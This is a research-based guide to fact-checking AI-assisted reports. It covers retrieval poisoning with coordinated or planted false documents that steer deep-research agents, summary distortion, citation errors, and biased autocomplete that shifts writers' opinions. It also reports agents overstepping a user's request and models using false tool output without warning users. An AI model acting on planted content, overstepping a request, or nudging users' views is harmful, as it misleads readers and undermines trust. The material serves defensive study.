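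This matters more to an ordinary writer than to someone monitoring propaganda, because most of an ordinary writer's premises are true. The check should therefore have three possible results: supported, contradicted and not found. A contradicted premise goes back to the person who made the request, with the evidence. A premise that was not found needs another search, perhaps in the local language, or a document from the person who supplied it.

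### When falsehoods agree

A false claim can spread across several sources, which then agree with one another. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues mention two examples in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines. Experiments on conflicting sources have found that repetition makes language models more likely to accept a claim, so they are especially vulnerable to falsehoods of this kind.

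In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu (2026) tested the effect of coordinated false passages. For each question, they wrote three differently worded passages that supported the same wrong answer. A search tool then chose five passages for a small model to read. The five included at least one false passage for 94.1% of the questions, and all three, a majority, for 52.9%.

When at least one false passage got through, the model gave the planted answer 57.6% of the time. Two defences that rely on agreement between passages reduced this only to 51.2%, and lowered the model's accuracy on questions without false passages from 32.8% to 21.6%. The defences worked fairly well against one false passage, with 22.8% of attacks succeeding, but 59.1% succeeded when there were three.

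Li and colleagues then treated close agreement as a warning sign. Their program removes a group of passages that closely resemble both each other and the question. This cut the attacks' success rate to 16.7% but also lowered ordinary accuracy to 19.2%, because accurate accounts of the same event resemble each other too. A version that removed only unusually tight groups kept accuracy at 31.5% but let 33.1% of the attacks succeed.

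Metales and colleagues tried removing copies instead. They inserted true and false claims into real news articles and used phi4, a mid-sized open model, to choose which claims to accept. They gave it either every report or only one from each group of apparent copies. A simpler rule used no model and accepted any claim that appeared in two separate groups.

| Claims accepted | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Any claim in two groups |
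|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 51% | 49% | 50% |
| False, spread by reprints | 57% | 9% | 1% |
| False, spread by a model's rewrites | 67% | 14% | 10% |
| False, in rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 45% |
| False, from two outlets that coordinated | 62% | 61% | 99% |

(The figures for reprints flatter the method, since the researchers had used the same text-matching program to find those groups in the first place.)

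The last column shows a mechanical version of the two-source rule. The rule stopped nearly all the reprinted falsehoods but accepted nearly everything from two outlets that had agreed on a story. It also rejected half of the true claims, because the researchers had given those claims only one origin. A writer who applied the rule to every fact would leave out many true ones.

Detecting shared mistakes has a similar weakness. In a simulation by Dong and colleagues, 1,000 sources that copied everything from one liar could not overturn a single true answer given by 25 other sources. When the copiers took only half of their other entries from the liar and filled in the rest at random, they looked independent, and six of them were enough to overturn such an answer.

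Asking several AI agents to vote does not help if they all read the same pages. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents that shared a feed accepted a rumour more than half the time. This happened both when they took a majority vote and when another model with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

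A program that compares only the text cannot distinguish two honest witnesses from two people who have agreed on a story. A writer can look outside the text for evidence from someone who has no stake in the claim or would prefer it to be false. In Harwick, the city's traffic lights may have been counting cars at every junction since long before the tram opened. Nobody would have collected those counts to support the operator or its critics, so they would be better evidence than ten more articles about the press release.

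## Placing checks in a long research project

A writer who checks the traffic figure for Harwick has the press release open, but a research agent usually doesn't have the source in front of it when it checks a figure. It reads a page, keeps a few lines of notes and goes on to the next search. When it writes the report, its model's input may include only those notes.

Suppose an agent is preparing a report on whether Harwick needs a second tram line. Early on, it finds the operator's press release and notes, "Operator claims traffic fell by a fifth, gives no counts." Later the notes grow too long for the context window, the system condenses them, and the line becomes "Tram cut traffic by a fifth." The agent then looks up how a fall of that size affects air quality and finds several sound pages. Its report recommends the second line because it would clean the air. Every citation in the air-quality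 section is correct, but the recommendation depends on the operator's unsupported claim about traffic.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, examined 2,790 runs by agents built from three models and two frameworks (programs that plan an agent's steps and pass text between them). Annotators found at least one harmful error in 67.7% of all runs and 36.9% of successful ones. Searches were frequent but had a fairly low error rate. The rate per step was much higher when the agent settled a question or wrote its final answer. Agents also often reused an earlier claim in later steps as if it were established.

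How often one error leads to another is less certain. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) traced six agents through tasks chosen because such agents did badly on them. In the five agents whose plans they could see, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned steps built on something the agent had earlier made up or misread. This suggests that agents rarely build on their own errors, but the figures exclude errors inherited from sources, because a note that accurately repeats a false page does not count as the agent's mistake.

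### Notes without origins

Condensing a text can change its claims. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, had a model reduce 300 quarterly company filings to about 4% of their length. Two other models rated each company's outlook as good, bad or neutral. The rating based on the summary differed from the rating based on the full filing 31.5% of the time, compared with 7% when the models rated the full filing again.

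Caveats, comparisons and other qualifying facts made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% of those in the summaries. Putting the missing ones back restored the original verdict in 37% of the cases where it had changed, about twice as many as adding other facts from the same filing. When the prompt included an instruction to keep each point's qualifications with it, the share of changed verdicts fell to 21.2%.

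A summary can also mix what the agent found with the summarizing model's suggestions for what to do next. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a user who wanted to send a friend the film titles that the friend had requested. The summary turned this into an instruction to send the list of films, and the agent sent every title it had found. In 29 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen analysed, the failing action carried out an entry in the summary, and nothing the agent had observed supported 22 of those entries. Only about a fifth of the unsupported decisions and to-dos survived into the next summary, but each summary contained about four, so the model kept writing new ones and a single clean-up would not be enough.

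Each time an AI agent condenses its notes, Min and Chen's program checks every entry for a source and deletes those without one. This made agents 2.1% to 8.9% more reliable at chores in simulated apps and office software. In a research project, it would remove the summarizer's guesses but keep the operator's traffic claim, which has a source.

Recording a claim's origin in the notes has a much larger effect on how firmly a model states the claim. One example in the *LaunderBench* tests is the founding date of an invented town, Veramoor. Several pages give it as 1204, but the date comes from one anonymous forum post whose author was guessing. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly about 100 such cases, it recognised the weak origin in 97. When it wrote its answer from its own summary, without the pages, it called the claim established in 76. Adding GPT-4o's own label for the claim's origin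 to the summary reduced that to three.

The label describing a claim's support has to be correct. GPT-4o-mini recognised only 23 of the weak origins, and it still called 73 claims established when using its own labels. When Claude Opus supplied correct labels, four OpenAI models called none of the weak claims established in 400 answers and accepted all 384 well-sourced ones. But when a deliberately weak model wrongly marked some claims as independently supported, the answering models called them established in 159 of 164 cases. These were invented cases with one claim each, so labels might work less well in a long report with dozens of labelled claims.

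Many agents also hand parts of the reading to sub-agents, which return a summary without the document. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) put a false headline claim into such summaries for *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. On average, 14 models repeated the claim in 40.1% of their final answers, and the rate reached 94.7% in a test with questions about long documents. In related tests with altered search results and calculations, only 4.2% of the answers that used false material included a warning to the user, although some models' reasoning had included doubts about it.

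### One false document

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (July 2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of what a false document does to a finished report. They took 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, a standard test for research agents, and paired each with a false conclusion. One task was to explain how to model an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is unknown. The false conclusion was that the chemistry program Gaussian had a new setting that solved the problem, raised accuracy by at least 17.3% and was already used by 92% of research groups.

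Their system, MisKnow-Agent, used the model DeepSeek-V4 Pro to write documents supporting each conclusion. Combining four styles, three levels of institutional authority and five invented institutions at each level gave 60 documents per task. The researchers kept a document only if five models with web search all classified it as misleading, and people checked all 100 conclusions against authoritative records. After these checks and a manual quality review, 5,933 documents remained.

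The researchers planted the documents in the search results of two open frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, and ran each framework with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. They also tested Gemini Deep Research, which received the documents as local files alongside its normal web search. They counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion, not if it only quoted or refuted it.

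Without planted documents, none of the open systems' reports reached the false conclusion. With one planted document, an average of 54.7% did. The rate was 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five, so the extra documents added little. The number of documents had a larger effect on Gemini, whose rate rose from 27% with one to 54% with three, then levelled off.

The zero is unsurprising, since no agent would invent that particular software setting by chance. Extra documents had little effect, which looks odd given the experiments in which repetition helped a weak source outweigh a better one. One document was probably enough for an agent to accept the planted claims because, as with bixonimania, no other page contradicted them.

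The documents' position in the search results hardly mattered either. The open systems adopted the conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the documents came first, 65.5% when they were ranked by relevance, and 64.5% when they came last. An agent reads the whole list, so moving a doubtful page down to tenth place doesn't protect against its errors.

Each rate is the product of two others:

*share of reports adopting the conclusion = share of tasks in which the agent retrieved a planted document × share of those in which it then adopted the conclusion*

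With Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker retrieved a planted document in 72% of tasks and adopted its conclusion in 76.4% of those, or 55% of all tasks. DeerFlow with the same model retrieved one in 94% of tasks and adopted its conclusion in 80.9% of those, or 76% of all tasks. Most of the gap arose because WebThinker retrieved planted documents less often, so an agent that looks resistant to a false page may just not have found it.

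### Authority and appearance

The source's apparent standing and its format both affected how often reports adopted the false conclusion. The table gives the share of reports that did so when up to three documents of each kind were available.

| Planted documents | Open systems, average | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, high-authority institution | 61.0% | 54% |
| Papers, medium-authority institution | 57.7% | 46% |
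| Papers, low-authority institution | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog articles, high-authority institution | 53.0% | 41% |
| News articles, high-authority institution | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media or forum posts, high-authority institution | 37.5% | 28% |

Gemini almost never adopted the conclusion of a paper from an obscure institution, while the open systems adopted it almost half the time. This comparison is fairly clean because the instructions to the document writer varied only the apparent publisher between levels and required equally good writing at each. An agent that looked up the institution, as fact-checkers do, would have had a good chance of noticing that it did not exist.

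The effect of style is harder to interpret because the papers were also longer and more detailed than the posts. The instructions asked for papers of 1,200 to 2,000 words and posts of 120 to 300. Whatever the cause, an agent is more likely to believe a document that resembles a paper, so such a document deserves an early check.

### Late documents

The largest differences came from when the documents appeared. They were in the first list of search results, became available in later searches, or came at the end of the last list, just before the agent began to write.

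| Arrival of the documents | DeerFlow | WebThinker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 53.3% | 27.7% | 40.5% |
| During the research | 49.7% | 38.7% | 44.2% |
| Just before the final synthesis | 83.3% | 87.7% | 85.5% |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that when a false claim appears early in the research, later searches can still contradict or displace it. WebThinker condenses what it finds and drafts the report section by section, so an early document can drop out at more points. But WebThinker did slightly worse than DeerFlow when the document arrived at the last moment.

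Part of the gap may arise because the agent received a planted document during the research only if it matched a search, whereas the late documents always reached it. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because in the default setting the agents that had retrieved a planted document adopted its conclusion only about two-thirds of the time, well below 85.5%. The agent had also just received the late documents in full, while it may already have condensed the earlier ones. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the effect of having no further searches.

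Zhan and colleagues found that agents tended instead to make less use of pages they found late, even when those pages were more relevant. Both results can hold, because an ordinary late page adds a detail to what the agent already understands, whereas each planted document offered a complete answer to the question. The main concern is therefore late documents that appear to answer the whole question.

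### A prompt before and a review after

Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on DeerFlow, using documents in the form of papers from high-authority institutions. One was a general instruction added to the request. The agent was to treat everything it retrieved as unverified, and to state a claim that affected the conclusion as fact only if a primary source or independent reliable sources supported it. It was to qualify or omit claims with weak, outdated or conflicting support.

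The other was a review of the finished report by a second agent running on the same model. The reviewer listed the claims that mattered and searched for evidence on each. It kept supported claims, corrected contradicted ones, and qualified or removed the rest.

| Defence | Reports adopting the false conclusion, lowest to highest of three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Verification prompt | 37–57% |
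| Review afterwards | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Both defences helped every model, but by different amounts. Combining them worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. With Intern-S1-Pro, 57% of reports still had the false conclusion with the prompt alone, 58% with the review alone, and 62% with both. The difference of four or five percentage points may be chance, but there is no sign that adding a second defence helped that model.

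The reviewer was seriously handicapped because it searched the same pool, including the planted documents. A search for a false claim is very likely to return the page the claim came from, and the reviewer could then mark the claim as supported. In the Harwick example, a reviewer who searches for "tram cut traffic by a fifth" will find the press release and its eight rewrites again. The position paper *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a reviewing agent often shares the writer's evidence, and so confirms that the report is consistent without noticing that the evidence is bad.

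Verification prompts helped less in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. Telling six models to check conflicting results by using the tool again lowered their use of false search results from 75.4% to 70.0%, and of false sub-agent claims from 39.0% to 35.2%. A prompt to compare results with their own knowledge lowered the use of false sub-agent claims further, to 29.3%, but it also made the answers less accurate when the sub-agent was right. Searching again helped little because the researchers had changed the answer throughout the search results. An instruction to verify can only work if the agent has access to a source that doesn't repeat the error.

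### Flagged alone, adopted in a report

All five checking models had classified every planted document as misleading. Three of them also ran the research agents, so the same model could reject a document when checking it and still build a report on it when doing research.

The model's settings as a checker and as a research agent differed in almost every respect. As a checker, it received one document and had to decide whether the central claim was real. Its instructions were to be sceptical, search for the specific figures, look up the institution and distrust the document's own web address. It searched the live web, which contained none of the planted documents. As a research agent, it had a report to write and many pages to read, with no instruction to doubt them, and its searches returned the planted documents among the real ones.

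The perfect detection rate is also less impressive than it sounds, because MisKnow-Agent kept only false documents that all five checkers had caught. It rewrote any document that a checker took for real, and discarded those that still fooled a checker after rewriting. The prompt allowed a checker to call a claim misleading when it found no corroboration. This strict rule might also flag true claims from small or recent sources, and false documents alone can't be used to measure how often that happens.

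Other features of the experiment make its rates a poor forecast for everyday use. None of the documents were written by people, and each one addressed the agent's question directly, which false pages outside the experiment seldom do. By default, the documents had high authority and the format of a paper, the most persuasive combination tested. Each pairing of framework and model produced 100 reports per condition, so differences of a few percentage points between individual pairings mean little.

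DeepSeek-V4 Pro wrote the documents, powered some of the agents and judged all the reports. Its judgments seem reliable, since they matched those of human annotators on 99.7% of a sample of 300. A model might still be more easily misled by text it wrote itself, although the DeepSeek agents were the most easily misled in WebThinker but not in DeerFlow. The rates could be far lower on topics where accurate pages contradict the false one.

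### A schedule of checks

Nobody has tested a full schedule of checks, but these results suggest checking at intake, whenever the notes are condensed, just before the synthesis, and after it.

*At intake*, the agent or its user should check any document that supplies a claim the conclusion might rest on. The models rejected the planted documents when given one document in a fresh conversation and asked to look up the publisher and find the central figures elsewhere, so those conditions are worth copying. Anything the model can't find should go into the notes as "not confirmed" rather than "false". An agent that reads 100 pages can skip this check for the many that supply only background.

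*When the notes are condensed*, the origin of each important claim has to survive. A prompt printed in *FOCUS* (2026) asks the model to copy figures, quotations and names exactly and to give the source of each. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends also recording the date, the supporting evidence, how the model transformed it and how confident it is. For the traffic claim, the record might look like this:

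| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Car traffic in the centre fell by a fifth |
| Origin | Tram operator's press release; no counts published |
| Independent sources | One (eight news stories rewrite the release) |
| Result of checks | City audit found no measurable change |
| Status | Disputed; attribute to the operator |
| Used in | Air-quality section, recommendation |

The system should store the claim, its evidence and the result of the check in separate fields, as *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes, so that a later correction can change the claim's status without erasing what the agent originally found. When the system removes full pages from the agent's view, it should keep a copy and tell the agent that it has removed them. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that an agent has little reason to look for missing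 material if it does not know what is missing.

A label may not stop a model from using a claim. In Yang and colleagues' tests, marking search results as having low reliability reduced the use of false answers only from 75.4% to 70.3%, a much smaller effect than labels had in LaunderBench. However, LaunderBench counted answers that called a claim established, whereas Yang and colleagues counted any answer that used the false content. A label seems better at making a model state a claim cautiously than at keeping the claim out. If a check has disproved a claim, deleting it from the material for the draft is safer than marking it as unreliable.

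*Before the synthesis*, the search should pause while someone lists the claims that the conclusion depends on. The writer or a checking agent compares the note on each claim with the original page and corroborates the claim as the previous section describes. The writing model then receives the approved claims with their labels. Any document found later goes back to the intake check, even if it answers the question well. The timing results make this the most valuable place to pause, because no further research follows a document that arrives at this point. An early mistake is also easier to fix now than after three sections of prose depend on it.

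Commercial agents often go from question to report without pausing, but a user can add a pause by splitting the job in two. The user first asks for a table of claims, sources and exact supporting passages, with no report. After checking the important rows, the user starts a new conversation and asks for a report based only on those rows, with web search switched off.

*After the synthesis*, a reviewer should test the main claims on separate sources. In practice that means a different search tool or collection, with the pages behind the report excluded, and preferably a different model. The reviewer should receive each claim as a neutral question, such as "What happened to car traffic in Harwick after the tram opened?" Excluding pages by address will not remove every copy, so the reviewer also needs to know about the press release in order to recognise it elsewhere. No study here measured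 how much a clean collection improves on the 20% to 58% that the contaminated one left. (The next section covers which part of a system causes citation errors.)

If this review disproves the traffic figure, any text that relies on the figure must change, as well as the sentence that contains it. The last field of the Harwick record shows that this includes the air-quality section and the recommendation, even though their own citations are correct. Wang and colleagues built a similar ledger for finished runs, recording where each claim first appeared and which later steps relied on it. Models found the first error more often with the ledger's help.

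## Checking the draft and deciding what to publish

An editor can check whether each sentence in a finished draft is supported by its source and whether it is true. The first check requires only the draft and its sources, but the second requires evidence from outside them. Most automatic checkers do only the first, including some labeled "fact check".

### How a wrong date passes

Suppose the draft says that the Harwick tram opened in March 2019 and cites the newspaper paragraph, but the tram opened in May. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) uses three tests for citations. Link Works checks whether the cited page opens, Relevant Content whether it covers the sentence's topic, and Fact Check whether it supports the specific facts. The newspaper's page opens, is about the tram and gives March 2019, so the sentence passes all three tests despite the wrong date.

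Scoring each claim separately does not help catch errors that come from the source. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) has models answer questions from a written brief about a place, then scores each claim in the answer against the brief, even where the brief is wrong. If the brief mistakenly says March instead of May, an answer that copies "March" counts as correct, while "May" from the model's stored knowledge counts as a hallucination.

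If an editor corrects the date to May but still cites the newspaper, the sentence fails Fact Check, so the correction lowers the draft's faithfulness score even though it makes the draft more accurate. The editor has to replace the citation along with the date.

A checking model's prompt also needs to specify whether to check faithfulness to a source or factual correctness. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* compared seven AI judges with a human annotator who had labelled 900 short answers as true or false. The judges received a brief reference answer for each question. One prompt was about faithfulness to that reference and another was about factual correctness.

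| Judge and prompt | True answers wrongly flagged (of 499) | False answers missed (of 401) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, correctness | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correctness | 54 | 58 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged most of the true answers, often because they added correct details that the reference lacked. Claude's results changed much less, so two models can interpret the same instruction differently. An editor should ask the model to judge separately whether a claim is true and whether the source supports it, and tell the model that a fact missing from a source is not necessarily false.

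### Splitting a draft into facts

A typical checker works in four steps:

1. It splits the draft into atomic facts. "The area is dense, with 8,440 residents and excellent transit", an example from *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval*, contains three.
2. It finds evidence for each fact in the cited page, in all the supplied documents or through a new search.
3. It decides whether the evidence supports the fact, contradicts it or does neither.
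4. It reports the unsupported facts, and often a score.

The usual score is precision:

*precision = supported facts ÷ all facts in the draft*

A draft can score well on precision even if it contains very little information. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) tested explanations of Formula 1 racing strategy, for which the researchers had a complete list of the relevant facts. Among the leading models, the one with the highest precision covered only 46% of those facts. A draft about the tram that gave only the correct passenger count would score 100% on precision, even though it left out the delay, the budget and the traffic audit.

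A checker that uses only the supplied sources will not catch the error in the March date. A new search can catch it if it turns up the transport office's notice, but it may return the same newspaper again, as happened to the reviewing agent in the previous section. A search may also turn up nothing about a fact that is true but obscure.

*How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) describes other methods. Some programs have the model answer several times and treat changing answers as a warning sign. Others look for uncertainty in the model's internal calculations. Neither method compares the answer with a source, so both would probably miss an inherited error. A model that has the newspaper paragraph in its context is likely to write "March" confidently every time.

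### How many errors the checkers find

Researchers usually measure a checker by planting errors and counting how many it finds. *To Err Is Human* (2025) planted 90 mistakes in AI papers, and also had people examine all 316 problems that the checker flagged in 60 published papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven systems. *ScientistCrew* (2026), which presents AI agents for writing and checking papers, describes a small test that planted citations to the wrong papers and claims that went beyond their evidence.

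| Test | Planted errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| *To Err Is Human* | 60% | 53 of 316 flags (17%) |
| Litvak, best system (GPT-5.5) | 71% | Not measured |
| Litvak, worst system (Reviewer3) | 30% | Not measured |
| Litvak, all eleven systems together | 93% | Not measured |
| *ScientistCrew* | 100% | Two flags on unaltered claims |

The differences depend heavily on the planted errors. *ScientistCrew*'s agents had a narrow task, and a citation to the wrong paper is easy to recognise once the checker has both texts. The errors Litvak first planted were also too easy to find, so he made them subtler, partly by deleting important information. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of such tests, notes that a score depends on both the checker and the test, so nobody should expect 71% on a different kind of draft.

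Using several different models helps more than running one model repeatedly. In Litvak's test, running the same model three times found no additional errors, but combining the general-purpose models raised the total from 71 to 91 out of 100, and the two commercial review tools added two more. The systems still missed some of the same errors, because if their misses had been unrelated, the eleven together would almost certainly have found all 100.

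All seven errors that no system found were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that its authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. An editor can look for omissions by checking the draft against a list of what texts of that kind should contain, such as the funder, the date of the data and the other side's best evidence.

Someone also has to read the comments. The eleven systems produced 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper, many of them presumably duplicates. Some comments that matched no planted error may have identified real problems in the original papers, but nobody checked. For a short draft, running two models from different companies is probably a better use of an editor's time than running eleven.

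Checkers have most trouble when a citation is nearly right. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, sorted such errors into nine types and tested eight models on 1,453 citations, many of which the researchers had distorted on purpose. The models had less trouble with wrong numbers and reversed findings than with errors of meaning, such as extending a finding about Twitter to all social media. Letting a model reason before it answered raised its score for naming the error type by 13 points out of 100, but raised its score for judging whether the citation was correct by only 1.4 points.

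People make these errors too. Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 review of medical journals, which estimated that 25.4% of citations contained errors and 11.9% contained major ones. A passage copied from a published paper with its citation therefore needs the same check as one written by a model.

### Working links and missing pages

Onweller and colleagues ran their three tests on reports that 14 models had written from web searches. The leading models' links nearly always worked, but the linked pages often did not support the sentences that cited them.

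| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

More searching made unsupported citations more common. When the researchers raised the limit on an agent's searches and other tool calls from two to 150, the share of citations that supported the claims they were attached to fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links remained as good as before.

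These rates may be too harsh, because the program assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered every uncited sentence before it, and it counted a fact as a failure if the judging model was uncertain. But the gap between how often cited pages are relevant and how often they support the text is too large to ignore, and checking only that a link leads to a page on the right subject will not reveal unsupported claims.

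Some links lead nowhere. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten models and agents had cited. Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% did not open. For between 3% and 13%, the Wayback Machine, a large public archive of web pages, had no copy from any date either, so the researchers classed those addresses as invented. (Some may have been real pages that the archive never saved.)

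Research agents invented 10.7% of the web addresses they gave, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary web search. Google's agent accounted for most of the difference, with a rate of 13.3% compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's. These were 2025 systems, and newer ones may do better.

A simple remedy for dead links is a program that tests whether an address opens and, if it does not, looks for an archived copy. Rao and colleagues gave three models such a program, so they could replace bad links before finishing their answers. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because sites block automated visitors, so a person has to open those.

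A dead link and an invented one need different treatment. If an archived copy exists, the editor can read and cite it. If no trace of the page exists, the claim has lost its only support, and citing another page that happens to support it would hide the problem. The editor should treat the claim as new and corroborate it.

### Which agent made the mistake

Many research agents consist of several models with separate jobs. One reads pages, another writes notes, and a main agent assembles the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues traced unsupported sentences in finished reports back through three such systems.

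Their method begins with the main agent and compares its sentence with the material it received. If the sentence does not follow from that material or the citations have gone wrong, the method blames the main agent and stops. Otherwise it repeats the test on whichever agent supplied the supporting passage. It ends when it finds a mistake or reaches the original web page. There are four kinds of mistake:

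| Mistake | Example from Harwick |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The report gives fourteen stops, but no note mentions stops |
| Reliance on uncited material | The report uses a note about the budget that never had a source |
| Missing citation | The note names the city audit, but the report gives no source |
| Insufficient citations | The sentence draws on the audit and the press release but cites only the release |

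In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the main agent caused 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 30% of its errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes. The main agent's share was 52.6% in MS-Agent and 100% in TrajectoryKit, which uses a smaller model and often cited real pages for invented statistics.

AI-Q's main agent made mistakes in 30.9% of the sentences the researchers sampled, compared with 70.8% for the agents that wrote the notes, so the 84.7% does not mean that the main agent was the least reliable part. Many bad notes never reached the report. The method also stops at the first mistake it finds, so if both agents mishandled the same fact, it attributes the error only to the main agent.

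Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q: replacing the notes with extracts from the original pages, and telling the main agent not to use information without a citation. Each change raised the share of sentences supported by their citations from about 65% to 70%, with no clear loss of quality. The test covered 50 tasks, and each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so chance may account for some of the gain. Still, both changes take little effort, and anyone who writes from notes can copy them by keeping the exact source passage beside each note.

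The method matched human judgments on 76% of 50 test sentences. It assumes that the original pages are correct, so it would trace the March date back to the newspaper without identifying an error.

### What human reviewers catch

Few readers open the sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Only about 1% of visits to a results page with an AI summary led to a click on one of the summary's main cited sources.

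People who have been told to check do not check much more. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, a small study, 12 students were told to evaluate each answer's accuracy, yet on ChatGPT, where they checked most, they clicked on only about 12% of the references. In Li and Aral's much larger experiment, people spent more time on answers with references but showed no sign of noticing when the references were invalid.

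Professionals also check selectively. Clinicians surveyed for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026) said they verified 70% of AI-drafted text on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, while those who had seen errors checked more. The survey could not determine whether they skipped only the safe passages.

People are much more likely to read the evidence when it is next to the claim. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI system's verdicts on eight claims. Two evidence documents were available in the same window, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Participants accepted the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. The experiment had no group without documents, so it cannot show how much the documents helped.

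An AI-written explanation can discourage this reading. In the same experiment, 83% of the people who received no explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who received one. The explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted wrong verdicts. But in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, adding a fluent explanation to a wrong answer with sources raised agreement from 68.2% to 76.9%. A finished draft with citations similarly combines fluent explanation with sources.

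Explanations are more useful when readers can test the reasoning. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Those who saw an AI explanation answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer, but they still rejected fewer than half of the AI's wrong answers. Readers can find a gap in a logical argument by thinking about it, but they can't check a fact that way, such as the month a tram opened.

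Expertise is not a reliable defence either. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites a trial in which a systematically biased AI lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations based on the medical images did not significantly protect the clinicians.

Reviewers who notice a bad citation may not pursue it. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed researchers, and 64.9% said they would mention a single incorrect citation, such as one with a wrong year, in their minor comments on a paper under review. 59.6% said they would immediately reject a paper with several incorrect or fake citations. One wrong citation is often harmless, but it is a reason to check a few more.

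These findings suggest giving the reviewer a sheet with each important claim beside the exact passage meant to support it, without the model's explanation. The reviewer reads the passage before the claim and marks any difference. This checks only whether the source supports the claim, so the sheet also needs a column for independent evidence. Nobody has tested this exact arrangement, but the reviewer doesn't have to open links and doesn't see the model's explanation, which is the text most likely to reassure them.

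### Editing a slanted draft

A slanted draft can change the opinions of the person working on it. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those who used a biased assistant were twice as likely as people writing alone to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant.

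Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Participants wrote about contested issues, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. As they wrote, an assistant suggested ways to complete their sentences that favoured one side. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that participants' opinions moved towards that side by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The opinions of the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions also moved.

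A preprint of *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* reports that most participants did not notice the bias in the suggestions, and that warning them before or after the task did not reduce its effect. Warnings may work better in other settings, since *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that they made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias.

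*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. People writing with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. An editor can make the same mistake with the Harwick draft by approving its sentences about delays and disputes, which are all accurate, without thinking about the budget.

The experiments used suggestions that appeared during writing, and editing a complete draft may have a weaker or a stronger effect. As a precaution, the editor can write down the main facts and a tentative conclusion before opening the draft, then compare these notes with it. On a contested subject, a colleague who has read only the sources can make the comparison.

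### Wording the evidence

After the checks, the editor has to decide whether to keep each claim and how firmly to state it. A fact that a suitable record confirms needs no hedge. "The tram opened in May 2019" is better than "According to the transport office, the tram opened in May 2019", because the longer version suggests the date is still disputed. A citation is enough to show where the date came from.

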